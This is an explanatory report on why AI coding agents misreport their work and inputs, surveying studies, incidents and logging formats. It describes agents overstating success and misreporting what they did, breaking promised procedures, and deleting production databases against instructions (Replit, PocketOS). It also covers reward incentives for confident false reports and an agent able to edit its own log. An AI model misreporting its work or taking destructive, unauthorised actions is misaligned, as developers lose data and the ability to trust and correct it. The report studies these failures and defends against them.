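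Agents reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58% of the problems, less often than they broke instructions (38.33%) or misread intentions (26.95%). In one case, a developer asked the agent to verify that a feature was complete. The agent replied that all ten tasks were done, and the developer then got an error about a missing database column. In over a quarter of the problems with inaccurate reports, the agent had also violated an explicit constraint, for example by reporting that a condition set by the developer had been met when it had not.

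The 22.58% is a share of complaints and the 37.24% is a share of reports, so the two figures don't conflict. The first share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the total number of problems per user message fell, so false reports may not have become more frequent. Part of the rise may come from the growing number of sessions with command-line agents, where self-reporting made up 26.66% of problems, compared with 20.36% in code editors. Within each group, the trend was upward but not statistically significant.

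Baumann and colleagues cite a far lower estimate for SWE-chat from the research lab Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions. The estimates probably differ because they use different criteria. Yang and colleagues counted a report if even one claim went beyond the evidence, including wrong quantities and technical explanations, while overselling success is a narrower category.

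### What the false claims were about

To classify the errors, Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 cases that Tang and colleagues had annotated as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. This left 395 claims, and the records showed what was wrong with 339 of them. A claim could belong to more than one category.

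| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent wrote "Done" after pushing the work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent stated a possible cause of silent audio as a fact |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent called a new release healthy, but the check applied to the old one |

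Many of these reports described real work. The agent that wrote "Done" had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed a branch, but the pull request was tracking a branch in another repository. A reviewer who looked only at the test results would have found nothing wrong.

Misattributed evidence is the category closest to the question of inputs, but most of its claims involve other errors. In 13 claims the agent credited its work or results to the wrong object, such as a different part of the interface, and in 12 to the wrong version. Only three claims, or 0.9% of the total, gave the wrong source for a piece of information. In one, a user pasted HTML into the conversation and the agent said it came from the app's onboarding screen, when it matched a different component. That claim was about where the text came from, not what influenced an edit, so even this small category doesn't test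 the kind of answer a developer gets to "Why did you use `print()`?"

The faulty explanations likewise concern how software behaves, not why the agent acted. But the audio case shows how an uncertain statement can later be repeated as fact. An assessment the agent had delegated suggested that one component's output might not be receiving any sound. In its final report, the agent stated that the component produces a stream that "doesn't carry audio data", though nothing in the records had isolated that component as the cause. A developer reading the report could not tell that the explanation had started as a guess.

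After a user challenged a false claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.29 further user turns (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.57). These figures include finishing or repairing the work, so they overstate the effect of the false claim alone. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of the messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions, though broken software could account for some of the dissatisfaction.

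### Why source errors may be undercounted

This classification included a false claim only if a user noticed it, the agent admitted it and the records showed what was wrong. Errors about sources are less likely to meet each of these conditions than false claims of success.

Users usually discover a false claim that a feature works when they try the feature, but they are less likely to discover a false claim that the agent matched the surrounding code, because the program may work either way. Suppose agents made 100 false claims of success and 100 false claims about sources, and users challenged 50 of the claims of success but only 5 of the claims about sources. Even if the agents admitted every challenged error, source errors would make up only 5 of the 55 admitted errors, or 9%, although they were half of all the false claims.

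The requirement of an admission also excludes cases where the agent stands by its mistake. Claude Code told Gareth Dwyer that he had written a message that Claude Code itself had written, and it stood by the claim, so that exchange would not have qualified. An agent that can't tell where a piece of text came from may be especially unlikely to admit that it named the wrong source.

The records can also show that an agent didn't read a file it claimed to have read, but they can seldom show that it misreported which file influenced an edit. Yang and colleagues did not classify 56 claims because the records didn't establish the relevant facts, and disputed claims about influence would usually fall into that group.

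False claims about sources may still be rare, which would partly explain the low figure. If agents seldom mention sources in their reports, they have few chances to get them wrong. The 0.9% is a share of admitted false claims, and nobody counted the correct claims about sources that the same agents made, so it doesn't show how often such claims are wrong.

### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to check a report before the user sees any problem. It receives the report and the session up to that point, identifies the claims it can check, and compares each one with the records. It looks for the types of error in their classification, such as a test result that belongs to an older version. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked it, in a single request, to find any unfaithful claims.

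They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The main score, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores for finding faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector reached 93.06% and the simple request 80.42%. The published precision and recall imply the following counts:

| Method | Unfaithful claims found | Unfaithful claims missed | Faithful claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
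| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
| Simple request | 289 | 195 | 78 |

About one claim in five was unfaithful, and the simple request missed 40% of those. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected this error, but the simple request missed it. FaithDetector also raised some false alarms. For example, it rejected a claim that installing packages had created a file, because nobody had checked afterwards that the file was there.

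The same team wrote the classification, labelled the claims and built the detector, so the detector may share some of the labellers' mistakes. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the classification and how much from the more structured procedure.

A detector of this kind could catch the hypothetical agent that wrote `print()` and claimed to have matched the surrounding code, because the modules the agent had opened used a logger. If those modules had also used `print()` but AGENTS.md was the real influence, the detector could not catch the false claim.

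### Promises to follow a procedure

Agents also make statements about their work before they start. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested whether they follow through when a user specifies a method. A typical instruction is to open each of 50 files individually, without scripts or other agents. Statements about such a method bear on inputs more directly than most claims in a work report, because an agent that runs a batch tool and receives a summary has not read the files' text.

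Shin's benchmark, BS-Bench, compares what an agent says with the tool calls it makes. It measures the gap between the share of sessions in which the agent agrees to follow a procedure and the share in which it does so. In the default condition, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions but never followed the procedure, a gap of 100 percentage points. None of the six models tested followed it in any of their ten default sessions.

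The result depends heavily on the wording. Shin summarises the default condition only as "check these files", so it is unclear how firmly it ruled out a batch tool. When told explicitly not to read the files in a batch, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini always complied, Llama 3.3 70B complied 10% of the time, and GPT-4o never did. Removing the batch tool raised compliance across the models from 0% to 74.7%. All six models are now old, and Shin is the paper's only author.

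Shin also argues that nobody can detect the gap from the agent's text alone. The argument relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that analysing a message cannot reveal more about the agent's actions than the message contains. This limits what a reader can learn, but a message can still contain some information. When nine people read only the text, their majority vote was wrong for all 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. Language models given the same task were right 40–53% of the time on average, and 60% at best, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. The tool log was enough to determine the answer in nearly every case.

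An agent can also break a promise without making a false report. It could agree to read each file, use the batch tool instead, and then report that it used the tool. Comparing promises with tool calls doesn't show how often agents did this.

Agents' compliance with Shin's instructions varied with the kind of procedure. When told to mask personal data before analysing a file, they did so in only 4% of sessions, but when told to record a rationale for every decision, they did so in 97%. The test checked whether each decision had a rationale, but not whether the rationale was true.

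## Why do agents give wrong accounts of their inputs?

An agent's rationale for a decision can be wrong for several reasons. The agent may be guessing at what drove an earlier edit, or the text that would show the reason may no longer be in its context. It may have read instructions that the user can't see. The developer may ask a leading question, and training may favour accounts that sound good. The evidence for these causes ranges from a documented bug to little more than a reasonable suspicion, and each needs a different remedy.

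### An explanation is a new piece of text

When a developer asks "Why did you use `print()`?", the harness adds the question to the context and the model generates a reply the same way it generated the edit. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a true account of how the model produced its original output would refer to the training data, parameters or activations involved. If the model can't access that information while generating the explanation, the explanation can't include it. Asking for the output and the explanation in a single prompt may change the output, but the explanation still has no link to the process that produced the output.

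Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they describe. One example comes from the New York lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and treated its reply, that the case was in the standard legal databases, as a check on its earlier output.

In the `print()` example, the agent's context still holds the line in AGENTS.md, the two modules and the edit. The agent can read these as a reviewer would. A careful reading suggests that the edit followed AGENTS.md, because the modules use a logger. The answer "I matched the surrounding code" reflects a careless reading, and the agent may give it because programmers so often say it. Both answers would be inferences. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues more generally that "plausibility is not source tracking".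 A fluent reason may be a useful hypothesis without identifying where a decision came from.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that would make sense of the answer, not a list of activations, and that models can often supply those reasons. Sarkar accepts that people rarely mention neurons when they explain their own behaviour either. But a good justification may not tell someone debugging AGENTS.md which text to change.

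The weak point in Sarkar's argument is its "if" clause. In the standard design of a language model, the activations for each word depend only on the text up to that word. If the earlier text is unchanged, the activations that preceded the edit are available again when the model writes its explanation. It takes experiments to find out whether models use them.

### What models can report about themselves

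Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models could detect changes made directly to their activations. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern for each of 50 random words, then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, Lindsey injected one of the recorded patterns. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of these trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. In one failure, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

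Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a developer's question, because it concerned something the model had apparently already said. The model read a sentence and said what word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". When asked about the word afterwards, the model usually said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but injected the pattern for "bread" as the model read the sentence. The model became more likely to claim that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no such effect, so the model's answer must have drawn on its earlier activations.

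This counts against the strictest version of Sarkar's argument, but it gives less reason to expect accurate accounts, because the model had not chosen the word and the reason it gave was invented. Similarly, a coding agent might have information that it was about to write `print()`, and so recognise the edit as its own, but have no information about which file had made `print()` likely.

Other researchers doubt that the models in such tests are observing themselves. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that "my activations were changed" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. They added trials in which only the prompt was odd, with text such as "You are obsessed with X". Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers let the models give a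 third answer, that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. The researchers could not test Claude, since only Anthropic can alter its activations.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a result more relevant to `print()`. An earlier study gave models text that contradicted their training, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly each answer registered inside the model. Given some examples, models could partly predict these measurements, which suggested they could detect whether they were relying on their training or on the text. Singh and colleagues matched or beat those predictions with simple classifiers that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome". For the strength of the trained answer in Gemma 3-27B, the classifier was right 57% of the time and the model 48%. The models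 may still have used internal information, but these scores were possible without it.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found a more positive result. Its researchers changed a model's hidden activations without changing the visible input, before the model had written anything that could reveal the change. This affected the model's reports, so they depended on its internal states. All these injection experiments are still very different from a coding session, where the developer wants to know which part of a long visible input affected the agent's decision.

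Models also have some knowledge of their stable preferences. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 fictional people. Each person made one kind of decision, such as choosing a flat, and gave random weights to five features. If option *o* has feature values *o*₁ to *o*₅ and the person's weights are *ω*₁ to *ω*₅, its score is

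*ω*₁*o*₁ + *ω*₂*o*₂ + … + *ω*₅*o*₅,

and the person chooses the option with the higher score. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their own choices, they reported how heavily they weighed each feature. These reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that the models' choices implied. Versions of the models without this training managed only 0.10 and −0.01.

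A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so the reports were informative but often wrong about individual features. Learning a preference may also have taught the models to describe it, so Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the reports came from introspection. On this evidence, a coding agent might correctly report that it tends to use `print()` in small scripts, but the evidence doesn't show that it could separate this habit from the effect of one line in AGENTS.md.

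### Does the agent know more than an outside reader?

If another model can read the same transcript and name the source just as accurately, there is no special reason to ask the agent. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that could write a sentence and then correctly report its own temperature, the setting that controls how varied its wording is. Later tests showed that the model was judging by the sentence's style, which a different model could do equally well.

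*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence on whether models can introspect mixed. In one study it covers, a fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

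*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether reading a model's explanation helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a related question. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, and they seemed to contain information that an outside observer lacked. Sarkar's conclusion that models "cannot explain themselves" is therefore too strong as a claim about what explanations can be used for.

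The developer in the example can likewise test "I matched the surrounding code" by ablation, whether or not the agent can introspect.

Asking an agent for its reasons before it makes an edit is a weaker remedy, because the model's choice may already be fixed by then. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could read a model's final answer from its activations before it began to reason. When they changed the activations to favour a wrong answer, the model's reasoning sometimes included made-up facts that supported that answer.

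### When the text has gone

An agent can't quote text that is no longer in its context. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so the model can see on later turns why it made earlier edits. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing it on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a follow-up message in the middle of a task, even the reasoning from that task disappeared.

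Claude kept working, but "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen" its actions, as Anthropic put it. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10.

Several open-weight models and older Claude models are designed to drop their reasoning from earlier turns when the user sends a new message. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and their successors keep that reasoning by default. If a model drops its earlier reasoning, asking "Why did you use `print()`?" can remove the best evidence for the answer.

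Suppose the agent's reasoning before the edit included "AGENTS.md asks for `print()`, so I'll use that even though the modules use a logger." While this is in the context, the agent only has to repeat it. Once it is no longer there, the agent must work out the reason from the files and the edit. If the harness has also compacted the session, the agent may have only a summary such as "Added a progress message, following project conventions," which it could easily expand into "I matched the surrounding code."

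The reply could be even more misleading if a colleague corrected AGENTS.md during the session and the harness reloaded it after compaction. The agent could then wrongly rule out AGENTS.md as the source, because the corrected file would no longer contain the text that influenced it. When a subagent reads a file and returns a summary, the main agent may be able to identify the subagent as its source but not the file.

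The loss of text is well established, but Anthropic did not measure how it affects explanations. Restoring the reasoning would not correct every account, because the hint experiments showed that models often leave influential inputs out of their reasoning. The remedy is to save the full session, including the reasoning and the version of each file the agent read, then restore a copy of the agent to the moment after the edit and ask it which inputs shaped that edit.

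### Instructions the user can't see

A user of the code editor Cursor reported a different problem in *Agent can mutate repository content for reasons outside user intent*, a post on its forum. The user had asked an agent running GPT-5.4 to change some dependencies for Ansible, a tool for configuring servers. The agent also replaced mentions of `grep`, a search command, with `ripgrep`, a newer alternative, in documentation written for people. When the user asked why, the agent said that its internal guidance about tools had prompted the change, but it refused to show the text of that guidance.

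The agent may have been right, but the only evidence for the hidden guidance was its own account, which the user could not check. In its reply, Cursor neither confirmed nor denied that such guidance had caused the edits. It said that agents are known to go beyond their task, and suggested adding a rule against changing documentation. It also called the complaint about hidden instructions valid, but gave no date for a fix.

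The user replied that such a rule would not show whether an edit came from the request, the repository or Cursor's prompt, and contrasted Cursor with Codex CLI, which publishes its prompt. The published file helps, but it doesn't include the system message that OpenAI's server controls.

Hidden lines in a system prompt can have effects that even the developer doesn't expect. On April 16, 2026, after weeks of internal testing had revealed no harm, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests while removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and in one test the new line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. Since Anthropic had to remove lines and compare results to discover the effect,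 a user could hardly have learned of it by asking the agent.

A limit like this also leaves less room for explanations. The accurate report suggested earlier for the `print()` edit is 39 words long, which is too long to fit between tool calls and over a third of the word limit for a final reply.

Suppose instead that a hidden prompt had told the agent to prefer `print()` in short scripts. If the agent treated the prompt as confidential, or had been told not to mention it, it would have to leave the real source out of its reply. It might then name AGENTS.md or the modules because those are the only sources it can mention. Removing the line from AGENTS.md and running the agent again could show that the cause lay elsewhere, but only someone who can change the hidden prompt could tell whether the cause was a hidden instruction or a habit learned in training.

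Vendors could solve most of this problem by publishing their prompts. If they won't, they could at least allow an agent to say "an instruction I can't show you affected this edit". The developer would then know not to search the repository's files for the cause.

### Questions that suggest their answers

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his production database during a code freeze. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, the agent admitted "a catastrophic error in judgment" and said it had violated his trust and instructions. It also falsely told him that the database could not be restored to an earlier version.

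In the quoted part of its confession, the agent condemns the deletion in terms an angry customer might use but doesn't identify anything that led to it. Its false statement about the database may have had a simpler cause. TechTarget reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". If the agent lacked the instructions for restoring a database, it may have guessed. The case is therefore better evidence that agents state guesses as facts than that questions steer their answers.

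Another agent made a similar confession in 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to the company's cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published what the agent wrote afterwards. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes some of it, including a profane rule against guessing and a rule against destructive git commands. The agent said it had broken every rule it listed.

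Crane said the rules were consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and his own project's rules, so the agent had probably received them. But a broken rule doesn't explain why the agent deleted the data. The rule about git didn't cover the deletion, which the agent made through the cloud provider's interface, so the agent seems to have confessed to breaking a rule it hadn't broken.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found. The Verge cautions that some of the details come from the chatbot's own account. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* attributes the tone of the agent's confession to the obsequiousness that coding agents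 share with consumer chatbots.

The agents in these incidents admitted their errors, but models in a small controlled test usually justified wrong actions. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), researchers asked three models to explain actions that were demonstrably wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of 20, and a Gemini model justified 19, describing the errors as ways to save money or follow a forecast. The test has limits: all the actions came from another system, at least two of the models are old, and 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 58% to 92%. Still, the models seldom questioned an action when the prompt invited them to explain it.

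In the `print()` example, the wording of the question can lead the agent to give different accounts, neither of which mentions AGENTS.md. Asked "How did you keep this consistent with our code?", the agent may reply "I matched the surrounding code." Asked "Why did you ignore our logger?", it may reply "You're right, I should have checked the neighbouring modules", although it had opened both modules.

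A developer can measure this effect by making copies of the session just after the edit, asking each of the two questions in a separate copy, and comparing the replies. A better question would be "Which files or instructions mention `print()` or logging, and do they conflict?" The agent can answer that by reading, and the developer can check the answer against the files.

### Rewards for reassuring reports

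Training could also encourage false accounts if it rewards whatever satisfies the reader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader gives 0.8 points to a confident explanation and 0.6 to one that admits uncertainty, and deducts a full point for a claim it finds to be false. If the grader catches false claims with probability *q*, a confident but false explanation earns 0.8 − *q* on average, which is more than admitting uncertainty earns whenever *q* is below 0.2. A grader can check "all tests pass" by running the tests, but checking "I matched the surrounding code" may take many reruns, especially if the surrounding modules use `print()` as the agent's code does. For claims like that, *q* could be close to zero.

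The least established cause is that training may favour reassuring accounts. Training clearly affects how models describe themselves. Lindsey found that models without any assistant training often reported injected thoughts that weren't there, while the finished Claude models almost never did. That improvement doesn't show that training favours reassurance, and the confessions from Replit and PocketOS weren't reassuring either. A reward for pleasing the user could explain both a confession and a comforting excuse, which makes the idea hard to test with anecdotes. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same coding tasks, check the claims about sources for only one of them, and compare the accounts they give.

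If rewards are part of the problem, rewarding accurate accounts should help. Plunkett and colleagues trained their two models further on the correct weights for half of the fictional people and tested them on the other half. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o mini. Reports about preferences the researchers had not trained into the models also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70 respectively. The best comparable result for people is about 0.80. All the tests used choices between options with numerical features, so it is unclear whether the improvement would extend to code.

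Such training could also go out of date if a model's behaviour changes while the examples used to train its explanations stay the same. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that the explanations followed the changed behaviour anyway, and described it better than the original examples did. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether models can also learn to describe their internal mechanisms, and whether a model explains its own better than a different model trained to explain them.

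A model can also learn to give correct reports without relying on the internal signal it is supposed to describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that models' reports could bypass this signal after ordinary fine-tuning, and that intervening on the model during training reduced the problem.

A coding agent could develop the same fault. If AGENTS.md were the true source in most of its training tasks, the agent might learn to name AGENTS.md whenever the file was present. It would then answer correctly in the `print()` example but give the same answer in a repository where the line in AGENTS.md had no influence. Training would need to include matched tasks in which the same line is present but reruns show that it makes no difference.

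## What can the harness record without asking the model?

Everything a coding agent reads passes through the harness on its way to the model, so the harness can record the agent's inputs without relying on the agent's account of them. What such an observed record can support depends on when the harness writes each entry:

| When the harness writes | What it can capture | What the entry supports |
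|---|---|---|
| Just before it sends a request to the model | The full context, including instruction files | Exposure at that step |
| When it runs a tool | The call, its arguments and its result | What the agent did, and exposure to the result from the next step onwards |
| After a file changes | The new lines and the version they belong to | Agreement, once somebody compares the lines with the inputs |

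No entry in the harness's log can show that an input influenced a decision, because showing influence takes ablation or some other intervention. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, similarly puts observed evidence ahead of the agent's own report when deciding whether a task is finished. The report can mark an attempt as ready for checking, but only independently observed evidence can mark the work as complete.

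### Lists of loaded files

Users can already see part of this record through Claude Code's `/context` command or Codex's session log. But a list of file names doesn't show what text the model received. Someone may have edited AGENTS.md since it loaded, or the harness may have shortened it before sending it to the model. Compaction since the agent wrote the code may also have changed which files are in the context.

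The harness can record which version of a file it sent by storing a hash of the text, a short code computed from the text that in practice changes whenever the text does. An investigator can later compute the hash of each saved version of AGENTS.md and find the one that matches.

### Agent Trace

The best-known public format records who wrote the code, not what they had read. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is an open specification for marking which lines in a repository came from an AI model and which from a person. A record begins with the files that changed. Each file lists the conversations that contributed to it, and each conversation lists the ranges of lines it produced. For the invented `print()` edit, the fields might contain:

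| Level | Field | Required? | Content in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | `version`, `id`, `timestamp`, `files` | Yes | Format version, a unique ID, the time, and one file |
| Record | `vcs`, `tool`, `metadata` | No | The git commit, the agent's name and version, and any extra data |
| File | `path`, `conversations` | Yes | `import_data.py` and one conversation |
| Conversation | `ranges` | Yes | One range |
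| Conversation | `url`, `contributor`, `related` | No | A link to the session, the author, and other links |
| Range | `start_line`, `end_line` | Yes | 42 and 42 |
| Range | `content_hash`, `contributor` | No | A hash of the line, and a different author if one applies |

A contributor is labeled "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown", and an AI contributor can also have a model identifier. To find out who wrote line 42, a developer runs `git blame` to get the commit that last changed it, looks up that commit's trace, and finds the range that includes the line. The hash can help locate the code if it later moves.

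No field lists the files or instructions the agent read. A vendor could add them under `metadata` or link to them under `related`, but the specification doesn't define how. A reader therefore depends on the linked conversation to find out what the agent read. According to *Agent Trace* (2026), a post by Cognition, which also makes coding agents, conversations are linked because they can be too long to store in the trace and because leaving them out keeps personal data out of it.

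These traces may not link back to the context that created the code, because `url` is optional in the specification, although Cognition claims that a repository with these traces always will. The specification's smallest valid example records only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file. Even with a link, a developer can't check what the agent read if the vendor has deleted the conversation or saved it without the instruction files.

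Cursor says the format is not meant to establish legal ownership, trace training data, judge code quality, or require a particular interface. The format leaves storage to each implementation and has no settled method for handling git operations that rewrite or merge history. Cursor provides sample code that writes a trace when a file changes. If an agent runs a script that generates code, Cursor suggests comparing the files before and after it runs.

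Cognition names Cloudflare, Vercel, Google Jules, Amp, OpenCode and git-ai among the format's other supporters. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) placed the format in the "Assess" category of its technology guide in April and saw early signs of adoption, including support from Cline and OpenCode. But the specification, dated January 2026, is an early version (0.1.0) and has the status of a request for comments. Its schema accepts only two-part version numbers, such as "1.0", so it would reject the "0.1.0" in the specification's own examples.

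### A record of the whole conversation

A second proposal, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, is to store the conversation itself. Henk Birkholz and Tobias Heldt submitted it in February 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The latest version found (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) is dated August 31. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months and has no authority as a standard.

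A record must have a version, an ID and a session. The session must identify the model and its provider, and it contains a list of entries in order. It can also include the working directory, the git commit and the name of the tool that made the recording. There are five types of entry:

| Entry | Main content | Example from the `print()` session |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Text from the user or the assistant | "Add a progress message to the import script" |
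| Tool call | The tool's name and arguments | A request to open a neighbouring module |
| Tool result | The output and whether the call succeeded | The module's source code |
| Reasoning | The model's reasoning, as plain or encrypted text | A plan for the edit |
| System event | A change in the session | The start of the session or a change of permissions |

A complete set of tool results would prove that the agent had seen the neighbouring modules before the edit, and a reader could check that both used the logger. AGENTS.md is harder to identify because instruction files have no entry type of their own. Claude Code and Codex send them in a user message, so a converter might store AGENTS.md as a "user" entry that looks like a typed request. A vendor could name the source file in an extra field, which the draft allows but does not require.

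The format also can't restore information that the agent's original log lacks. In an earlier working copy of *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, Birkholz and Heldt (2026) compared the logs of five coding agents across 1,452 sessions spent fixing security flaws. All five recorded the names and arguments of tool calls, but only four recorded the results. Without the result, a reader knows that the agent asked to open a module but not what text came back. Cursor's logs had no timestamps, session IDs or model names. The comparison used software from February 2026, so these gaps may have closed since.

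The draft can also include a list of changed lines and their authors, much like the one in Agent Trace. Software could build part of that list from the tool calls that edited files. As of August, nobody had validated this part of the draft on real session data.

### What a signature protects

A person who controls an ordinary log can alter it, so the draft puts the finished record in COSE_Sign1, a standard format for digitally signed data. The recorder signs the record with a private key, and a reader checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the record since it was signed.

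*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, a slide deck presenting an IETF draft, claims "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". The draft's security section contradicts this. It says that a valid signature shows who produced the record but "does not guarantee the truthfulness of its contents", and that nobody can detect changes made before signing. If the harness never recorded AGENTS.md, the signature on the incomplete record will still be valid.

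The IETF draft *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), in its first submitted version, recommends identifying the recording tool separately from the agent, because an agent that controls its own recording can leave out or falsify entries. It also warns that attackers could interfere with the record as it passes from the agent to the recorder, into storage, and on to the person checking it.

Some formats also link the entries in a hash chain. If *e*ᵢ is entry *i* and H is the hash function, each entry gets the hash

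*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing the third entry of a ten-entry log changes the third hash and all seven after it. Stone (2026) claims in *AIVS*, another Internet-Draft, that such a chain shows that nobody has inserted, deleted or reordered any actions. That holds only if the reader has a trustworthy copy of the final hash. Otherwise, someone could cut entries from the end, or change an early entry and recalculate every later hash. The chain also doesn't reveal when the recorder failed to write an entry.

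### A graph of actions, files and policies

With a long list of entries, a developer may struggle to find the few that concern one file. Aryan and Ekaputra, in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, store the run as a graph instead. Each action is a point connected to the run it belongs to, the file it used and the action just before it. It also has a time, a tool, a status and, where relevant, the policy that allowed or blocked it. Three types of query then answer common questions:

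- "Why" retrieves the sequence of actions in a run.
- "Why not" finds blocked actions and the reasons for blocking them.
- "Impact" finds later actions that used the same file.

The "why not" answers can identify a real cause. In one example, the harness blocked a shell command because a rule prohibited network access. The harness applied the rule itself, so it could record the reason directly.

The "why" answers don't establish that one action caused another, because each link in what Aryan and Ekaputra call a "causal chain" records only which action came immediately before. If the agent in the `print()` example opened the second neighbouring module, which used the logger, and then made the edit, the graph would link the two actions. A developer could take this link as support for "I matched the surrounding code", even though the code didn't match. AGENTS.md might not appear in the graph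 at all, because the harness loaded it before the agent's first action.

A "what if" query finds actions that a developer might want to replay, but it doesn't replay them. In the evaluation, a prototype repaired only one small Python project, 15 times, and typical queries took between 13 and 31 milliseconds. Aryan and Ekaputra have not yet tested whether the answers are accurate or help developers find errors.

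### A log that labels its own gaps

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Dense BYOK*, pay more attention to what a recorder can miss. Their program is a research assistant for scientists, but like a coding agent it reads files, writes scripts and runs commands. The agent fills in a notebook, and the application keeps a separate log of the agent actions it observes. They separate the two because "a record the agent could author would not be evidence about the agent".

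The application adds one line to the log for each tool call. The line includes the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files the action read or wrote, with a SHA-256 hash of each. Every link between an action and a file also has one of three labels:

- "Observed" means the application saw the link. For example, the agent may have used the reading tool on a named file.
- "Inferred" means the application worked it out, but another action could have caused the same change.
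- "Declared" means the model claimed the link. The application never upgrades this label.

When the agent runs a command, the application compares the project folder before and after. If only one command could have changed a file, the application labels the link between the command and the file as observed. If two commands finished before the application could compare the folder, either could have changed the file, so the application labels both links as inferred.

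The recorder also marks each step where it reaches a limit, so a reader can tell whether there were no other files or more than it could list. It compares at most 20,000 files at a time, hashes files of up to 512 MB, and records up to 200 file links per step. If a tool's inputs exceed 4 KB, it records a shortened preview instead.

The log doesn't mark every gap. If a script changes a file without altering its size or modification time, the application won't detect the change. The before-and-after comparison only detects changed files, so it also misses files that a command read but didn't change, and coding agents often read source code with shell commands. The log doesn't record the versions of software libraries, and it doesn't yet cover work on remote computers.

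The paper's title calls the notebook "hash-chained", but the hashes Brueckner and colleagues describe identify files. They can reveal changes to a cited file, but not to the log itself. The agent has no dedicated tool for writing to the log, but the log is a text file in the project folder and the agent can run shell commands with the user's permissions, so it may still be able to edit the log.

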